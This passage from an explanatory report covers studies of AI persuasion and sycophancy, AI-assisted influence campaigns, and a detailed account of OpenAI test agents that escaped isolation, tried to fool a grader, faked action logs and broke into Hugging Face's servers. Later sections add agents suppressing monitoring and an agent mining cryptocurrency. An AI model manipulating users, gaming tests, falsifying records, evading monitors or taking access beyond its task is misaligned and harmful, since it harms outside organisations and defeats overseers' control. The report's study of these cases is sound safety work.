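In the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but 49 per cent of people changed sides with it and 46 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model had most of its advantage over the cards even without the instruction. Perhaps ordinary argument accounted for most of the persuasion, or perhaps the tactics won over some people and put off others. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might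 use guilt when someone is already resisting.

Health looks like an exception, because the instruction to manipulate raised the share who switched supplements from 41 to 55 per cent. But participants found the aim-only version repetitive and unhelpful on health, and rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable (3.32 against 2.78 out of 5). The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller, so some of the increase may have come from a livelier conversation. Nobody counted the tactics used in the health conversations.

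The 8.8 per cent figure is some evidence of disposition as well as capability, since this version was told not to deceive and still used tactics that the researchers classed as manipulative. In simulated conversations, where another AI played the participant, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model with an aim and 1.9 per cent for a model that only had to help the person decide. Models used more manipulation with simulated users than with real ones, so these rates may not hold in real conversations. The pattern suggests that a model seldom uses such tactics unless it has a reason to win a person over. The researchers supplied that reason, so the study does not show how often a model would acquire one by itself.

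*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on outright lies than the weak fabrication test in the 2025 persuasion study. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories they were unsure of with models that were allowed to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after conversations that promoted a theory than after those that debunked one. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, so someone who wants an AI to mislead people may have to get around its safeguards first.

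*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reported an earlier trial with 233 people, in which agents with hidden incentives shifted participants' choices towards harmful options in financial and emotional scenarios. Choices that cost people real money may be harder to change. In the DeepMind studies, the effect on what people did with their bonus was reliable only in finance. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to either than after no advice. In the Save the Children experiment, by contrast, the AI was instructed to raise money and did so.

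### What the effects come to across a million users

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. If we add the size of the audience and the fading of the effect, the number of people an AI moves is

*N* × *e* × *d* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of users, *e* the share who engage, *d* the effect on those who engage and *r* the share of the effect that lasts.

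Suppose a chatbot has a million users who, like the participants in the eight-week experiment, all start out opposed to or neutral about the position it promotes, and that they respond as those participants did. For the open conversation, *d* is 21 points, but only among people who have the conversation. For covert persuasion, *d* is 1 point. That figure is already an average over everyone in the group, including those who never encountered an argument, so *e* must be 100 per cent to avoid counting low exposure twice.

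Neither experiment on basic income measured *r*, so it has to come from other studies. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, which is the figure used in the table. Their 2026 follow-up found that about 15 per cent remained after a median of ten months. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 57 per cent remained after five weeks.

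| Case | Share who engage (*e*) | Effect (*d*) | People moved at first | Still moved after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, eight weeks | 100% | 1 point | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Open, everyone takes part | 100% | 21 points | 210,000 | 84,000 |
| Open, one in ten takes part | 10% | 21 points | 21,000 | 8,400 |
| Open, 1.7% take part | 1.7% | 21 points | 3,570 | 1,428 |

The result for open persuasion depends mostly on *e*, the share of users who engage. Between the second row and the last, *e* changes by a factor of nearly 60. By comparison, the confidence interval for *d* runs from about 17 to 25 points, and the estimates of *r* differ by a factor of less than four, even though they cover very different periods. The two approaches break even when 4.8 per cent of users (1 in 21) take part in the open conversation. The last row uses the reply rate from the American texting campaign that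 Tadepalli described, and even that rate overstates engagement, because most people who replied soon dropped out.

Data on ordinary use don't settle what *e* would be. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude are about politics, and that only 3 per cent of those end in advice or a recommendation. A broader Anthropic count, which includes public policy and social issues, comes to 5.75 per cent. The share of users who discuss politics could be much higher than the share of conversations about it. Someone who has 80 conversations in eight weeks, each with a half per cent chance of being political, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one political conversation. If political conversations cluster among keen users, as those about basic income seem to have done, the share of users would be lower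 than 33 per cent.

The effect of covert persuasion is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the 10,000 people in the table could be as many as 37,000, or the campaign could have backfired. A political campaign has to find and pay for each listener, but the owner of a popular chatbot could reach all its users by changing one instruction. With 100 million users instead of one million, the same 1-point effect would move a million people.

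A shift that small can decide a majority vote when opinion is almost evenly divided. For example, a ballot measure might be set to fail with 504,000 votes against and 496,000 in favour. If all million voters use a chatbot that covertly supports the measure, and 1 per cent of opponents switch, about 5,000 votes change sides and the measure passes with roughly 501,000. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so 1 per cent of opponents can reverse a margin of up to about one percentage point. If only half the voters use the chatbot, the limit is about half a point.

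The persuasion would also have to continue until close to polling day. If it stopped a month earlier and 40 per cent of the effect remained, only about 2,000 votes would change sides and the measure would still fail. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect smaller effects in a prominent race or on a more polarised issue. They point out that a chatbot can persuade covertly only through what it writes, so independent auditors could detect a campaign by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking its answers for a political slant.

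## Influence in everyday chats and organised campaigns

In every experiment described so far, someone gave the AI a position to argue for. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, but it can still change what people believe and do, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Propagandists and fraudsters also use the same products to influence people. These everyday and organised uses involve far more people than the experiments, but they rarely have a comparison group, so the evidence about their effects is much weaker.

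### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanned influence in a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked for Anthropic when the study appeared. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

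Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether their partner is being manipulative. If the chatbot agrees after hearing one side of the story, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If it tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may push aside a value they hold. If it drafts an angry message and they send it unchanged, they may regret sending it.

AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three distortions in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for beliefs meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. For values, it meant that the user systematically left moral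 judgements to Claude, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so these ratings measure the potential for harm. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that a distortion had affected the user, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message.

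The table converts the rates into daily counts for a service with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues consider conservative for a large chatbot. For beliefs, the daily count is 0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000.

| Distortion of | Severe potential | Daily count | Signs that it took hold | Daily count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
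| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 | None found | – |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 18,000 |

These are counts of conversations, not people, and one person with a delusion may have several a day. They also apply Claude's rates to a hypothetical service, but the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between chatbots.

Classification is a bigger source of error than sampling. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a moderate conversation rated as severe would still meet that standard. Moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. Other errors lower the counts. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and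 people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the chat to say so. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

The most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude seldom did so by inventing facts. Some users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". They took each reply as proof and came back with a more elaborate story. Other users asked for romantic messages word for word, and Claude wrote them and advised how many hours to wait before sending. Some who sent the messages later wrote that "it wasn't me".

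The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal subjects. About 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. Conversations about software made up about 40 per cent of use, but less than 1 per cent of them had the same potential.

Anthropic points out that these users asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them, so they were not passive victims of manipulation. Claude also had no hidden aim. But encouraging a delusion exploits a weakness even if nobody intends it, so the results in the severe cases are close to those of manipulation. How much harm Claude caused is unclear because the study has no comparison group. Some of these people might otherwise have turned to a fortune-teller or an online forum that agreed with them just as readily.

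### How training on approval produces flattery

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had adopted a value judgement or taken an action that was not really their own, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. A user whom Claude has helped convince that the neighbours are spies sees no reason to complain, unlike one who regrets sending a text message.

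A developer that trains on such ratings may therefore reward the behaviour without meaning to. OpenAI apparently did so in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

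OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during training. For the update discussed there, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could tip the balance. Suppose an accurate reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

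accurate: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering reply wins once *w* is more than one third. Training then makes the model more flattering, although nobody chose flattery as a goal.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably contributed, but the company did not show how much.

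OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, and some expert testers said that the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor safeguard because the new signal had rewarded the model for gaining approval.

Not every reward signal has this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that had also been trained to favour honest and harmless replies. Preference models predict which replies people will prefer and supply rewards during training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from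 barely changed the share of disempowering choices, so training on this signal would have neither encouraged such behaviour in Claude nor removed it. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Campaigns that people run with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns whose operators used Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI both grade such campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, which records how far material spreads between platforms and into the mainstream media. The scale does not measure how the material affected the people who saw it.

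Reach also differs from the number of readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) ranks a campaign that defended a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina at the low end of Category Four, because Argentine news sites carried some of its articles. Its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Another network ranks lower, in Category Three, although tens of thousands of people saw its posts.

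LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran the largest publishing effort in Anthropic's nine cases. It operated about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. Claude wrote original articles and rewrote real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The agency seems to have taken whichever side its clients paid for. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Two and says it intervened before the sites could build an audience.

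A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had an audience from the start, because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the campaign's material every day. The Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up the station in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, scored the staff's articles and recommended whom to dismiss. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Four but gave no audience figures and no evidence that listeners changed their minds.

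The clearest evidence about what determines reach comes from a network linked to Rybar, a Russian group whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the size of the following. The gap in followers, about 725-fold, would account for most of the 2,600-fold gap in views, leaving a factor of between three and four for the wording, the timing or luck.

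View counts can also be entirely artificial. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics with about 1,000 fake accounts. The platform's control panel let the user set how many artificial views a target would receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister.

No comparable figures exist for changed opinions or votes. Fraud provides the closest thing to evidence of an effect, because a victim's payment shows that the persuasion worked. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human operators used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the group was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based that estimate on what the scammers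 typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it. People also did much of the work, and the group found its victims through paid advertisements.

Newer cases show the same low engagement as earlier political campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese networks that had little or no visible engagement. One of them blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham research institute whose promotional posts got few views, although associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

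The companies can report only what they catch, and they have an interest in saying they caught it early. A skilled operator could avoid their monitoring by running an open model on private hardware. OpenAI describes a large Chinese effort that used locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The disclosed cases are good evidence that generating text is not enough to win an audience, but weaker evidence that AI-assisted propaganda generally fails.

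### What an AI with its own aims could take from this

An AI trying to sway the public would face the same problem as the French agency, which could produce thousands of articles but had hardly any readers. It would have to take over popular accounts, persuade their owners or build a following slowly. A widely used chatbot, by contrast, already has an audience that trusts it. About one conversation in 300 in the Claude study showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and some users asked permission before making everyday decisions. A manipulative chatbot would have an opportunity to influence these people that propagandists lack.

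For a takeover scenario, the more worrying campaign targeted individuals. Anthropic linked it to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The campaign's operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Winning over an engineer who has the right password would be much more like this than like posting tweets. Anthropic does not report whether the contacts did anything as a result.

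Sycophancy itself would be a poor tool for gaining power. It pushes each user further in the direction they already favour, so different users move in different directions. An AI with its own aim would need to move users towards whatever served that aim.

Neither body of evidence reveals much about models' own inclinations. People supplied the goals in the campaigns, and the models sometimes refused to help. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to get the Central African security forces to act against them. ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, though the operators apparently went ahead without it. These refusals show that training affects what a model will do for other people, but they don't show whether it would pursue something for itself.

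The GPT-4o update is slightly more informative, because it shows that a developer can accidentally train a model to flatter users and release it to hundreds of millions of people. A worse tendency could arise in the same way. But flattery requires no plan and no goal beyond the next reply, so the update does not show that training would produce a model that schemes.

### Whether unplanned influence is the greater danger

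Some researchers think the larger danger doesn't require scheming. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy and in culture, because institutions that no longer depend on people become harder to keep in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage in which people who work with AI outcompete those who don't, while the work they produce reflects their own values less and less. Barrett similarly worries that people will come to depend on and trust flawed AI agents. On this view, deliberate campaigns are the easier problem because a company can ban the people responsible, whereas unplanned influence comes from a product that its users enjoy.

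Others reply that developers can measure this influence and remove it through training. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared.

Yet among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This does not refute the reply, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users also complain about them less often, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the sample. But the rise does mean that a fall in sycophancy is not enough to show that the wider problem is shrinking, and Anthropic considers less sycophancy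 necessary but not sufficient.

The reply is convincing for flattery, which a developer can define, test for and penalise. Dependence is harder to address, because relying on advice is often sensible and a chatbot that refused to draft a difficult message for an adult who asked would be less useful. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself. Whether it does harm depends on what happens to people afterwards, which single conversations don't show, so the researchers call for interviews, studies that track users across many conversations, and randomised trials. Until those are done, the argument that unplanned influence is the greater danger rests on how many people it affects, and very little is known about how much it changes their lives.

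## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to attack it. This incident is better evidence than the persuasion experiments of what an AI might try on its own initiative.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, which a longer technical report supplements. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day, 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which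 record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote before acting.

Their independence had limits. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text. They also agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and warn that their account may therefore be too charitable to those agents.

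### How the agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs.

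OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and, in most cases, off the internet, but it had already seen several signs that this was not working. In May, agents in training whose tasks required files they could not reach began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service that supplied software. By 26 May some had found a way onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then. According to OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

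The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent working on a task it would later judge impossible started a new message board on the rebuilt service and asked for help. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

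Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated. They spent the next several days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

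The agents were organised. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some tried to find out how the grader worked, and others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Agents nearing the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might give the others useful information. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, but all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

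The impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold records of other AI systems attempting similar tests. On 10 July one of them found working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part, a figure OpenAI called accurate, according to the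 Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained keys to cloud accounts and to the company's internal messaging system. They also copied some private test data to places where anyone could read it.

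At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack lost momentum. Nobody has explained why they stopped, though Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

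By then agents were again targeting OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers that supported the company's virtual machines. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model. They found keys that earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain high-level access, and created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

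An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and realised that the two incidents were connected. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and says that the agents did not affect customer data. The outside investigators had no mandate to examine anything after 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of 19 July.

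### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100 agents, 97 hoped to learn about the grader or gain access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted logins or infrastructure that the whole group could use, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. When asked to pick each agent's main motive, the model chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

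OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. In both explanations the agents were trying to pass a test, and the two overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the grading. The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events somewhat better. Many of the agents had the flag and were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they needed a way to make the flag look honestly earned.

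The agents generally knew that they were going too far. The investigators found many passages in which agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and none in which an agent concluded that the attack was permitted. A few agents refused to take part, but most went ahead. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

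The agents were willing to break into a company's servers, but in one case they held back from manipulating a person. An agent that had gained access to an email account proposed using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access, and the first agent dropped it. This is a single exchange, and in the UK AI Security Institute's test the same summer, a model did try to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. But the exchange suggests that a model can treat hacking and manipulation quite differently, perhaps because its training dealt with them separately.

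### A search for power or a test taken too far

The agents showed real capability by finding software flaws that the software's makers did not know about and combining them into an attack on a company that employs security staff. Working as a group helped a great deal, and Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents working alone would probably not have matched some of the results. The group was also clumsy, with agents overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. By 13 July, they had still not found a general way to fool the grader.

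Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They chose to, while noting that it was out of bounds. That disposition goes well beyond what any of the persuasion experiments found. It also resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since the agents had a modest goal and pursued logins, administrator rights and control of other people's machines to reach it. Some went further and collected access because it might be useful to the group, with no clear idea of how it would help with their own tasks.

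The agents' behavior matched the other half of the prediction, that an AI will try to avoid being switched off, less closely. Some agents agreed to experiments that would end their own runs. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because these agents mostly thought the grader would fail them whatever they did. Even Omohundro's ideal agent would not resist if it had nothing to gain from continuing. The volunteers' concern for the other agents is harder to reconcile with his argument, which does not explain why an agent would give up its run to help another pass. OpenAI believes that the urge to communicate came from training agents to work in teams, and the concern for peers may have come from there too.

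The evidence points to agents pursuing a narrow task without limits rather than seeking power for its own sake. The agent that had handed out many of the assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might connect to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. An AI that wanted power would have had good reason to keep quiet, hold on to its access and look for more.

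The intruder's goal made little difference to Hugging Face at the time, because a defender watching an intruder take administrator rights can't tell whether it is after a grading script or the whole company. Hugging Face replaced its compromised logins, brought in forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to check their accounts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that the chief executive asked for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them.

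Whether agents are only trying to pass a test or are pursuing a long-term plan matters more for what happens after the break-in. Agents that are only trying to pass a test leave once they have what they need or see that it is not there, which limits the damage. The remedies are also more ordinary. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and trains them to distrust instructions from other agents. If the agents had been hiding a long-term plan, such training might only have taught them to hide it better. Even so, an intruder with a narrow goal can leave a lasting opening for others, as happened on 19 July, when agents from another model picked up the discarded keys.

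### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last warning.

One objection is that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. A test of hacking ability would be useless if the model refused to hack, so the company ran its models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", in a passage quoted by ITPro. Many of the test's tasks also had no honest solution. On this view, the incident shows what happens when people tell a persistent model to break into things and give it an impossible target, and it is weak evidence about how the assistant on someone's phone would behave. OpenAI's later experiments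 give this view some support. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven. Even a few attackers could matter, because in July one agent's discoveries drew in hundreds of others, although agents less inclined to attack would presumably also be slower to follow.

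The reply also conflates two kinds of missing safeguard. OpenAI deliberately switched off refusals because the test required it, but it had no such reason to leave the agents unmonitored. It already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models in training and of most coding agents used by its staff, but it had not extended them to these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. People had also seen signs of the problem in May and June and let the work continue. Much of the opportunity for the breach therefore came from ordinary oversights, which are likely to happen again at OpenAI or another company.

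The test was partly realistic. Developers run their newest models internally before anyone outside knows the models exist, often with fewer protections than the public versions have. If an AI gets out of control, internal use is a likely place for it to start.

Incidents at other companies make it less likely that the OpenAI case was a freak accident. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions in July and August. Anthropic's case involved break-ins at three outside organisations, and people had disabled some of the guardrails, as they had at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The similarities suggest that the tendency to misbehave is common among agents trained by current methods, but also that test conditions account for many of the most serious known cases.

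The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident also does not show an AI that nobody can switch off. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of the attack stopped when their runs stopped on 12 July.

The choice of target is a more immediate worry. The agents attacked Hugging Face on little more than a hunch that it might hold something useful. If they had guessed that a hospital or an electricity company held it, it is not obvious what would have stopped them from attacking there instead. One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access. Few people would want to rely on that kind of restraint to protect a hospital, though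 it might have prevented the worst outcomes.

### The response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires a model's reasoning to be monitored during tests and training that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the test or training. OpenAI has also restricted access to the research model that drove the attack.

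On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this endangers critical infrastructure and the public, and is therefore a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which suggests that the weaknesses exposed in July remained.

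OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general's office.

California's lawsuit may depend largely on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), whereas OpenAI described it in July as unprecedented. There is some evidence for both descriptions. No developer had reported hundreds of its agents attacking another company together, but OpenAI's timeline shows that agents were passing messages and reaching the internet six weeks earlier, and that staff did not stop the run after an alert on 27 June. The case is only a few weeks old, and the state's claims remain allegations.

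## What it would take to seize computing power and electricity

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's machines to try to pass a test. To gain lasting power, an AI would need machines it could keep and use for its own purposes. The closest reported case is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on ROME, a software-writing agent trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, without being told to, ROME used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by running calculations for the currency's network.

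The team learned of this when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the actions itself. In one case it had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. The agent's tasks required neither the connection nor the mining.

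It is much less clear why the agent did this. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. But they also report that the tasks did not require it. Omohundro predicts that an agent will gather resources that help it reach its goal, and nothing in the paper shows that ROME spent the money or had a plan for it. The agent may simply have imitated its training material, which came from about a million public code repositories, since mining software is common in public code. A malicious program hidden in a repository could also have started the mining when the agent ran it, although the researchers' reading of the logs makes this less likely. They do not report how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, or who received the money.

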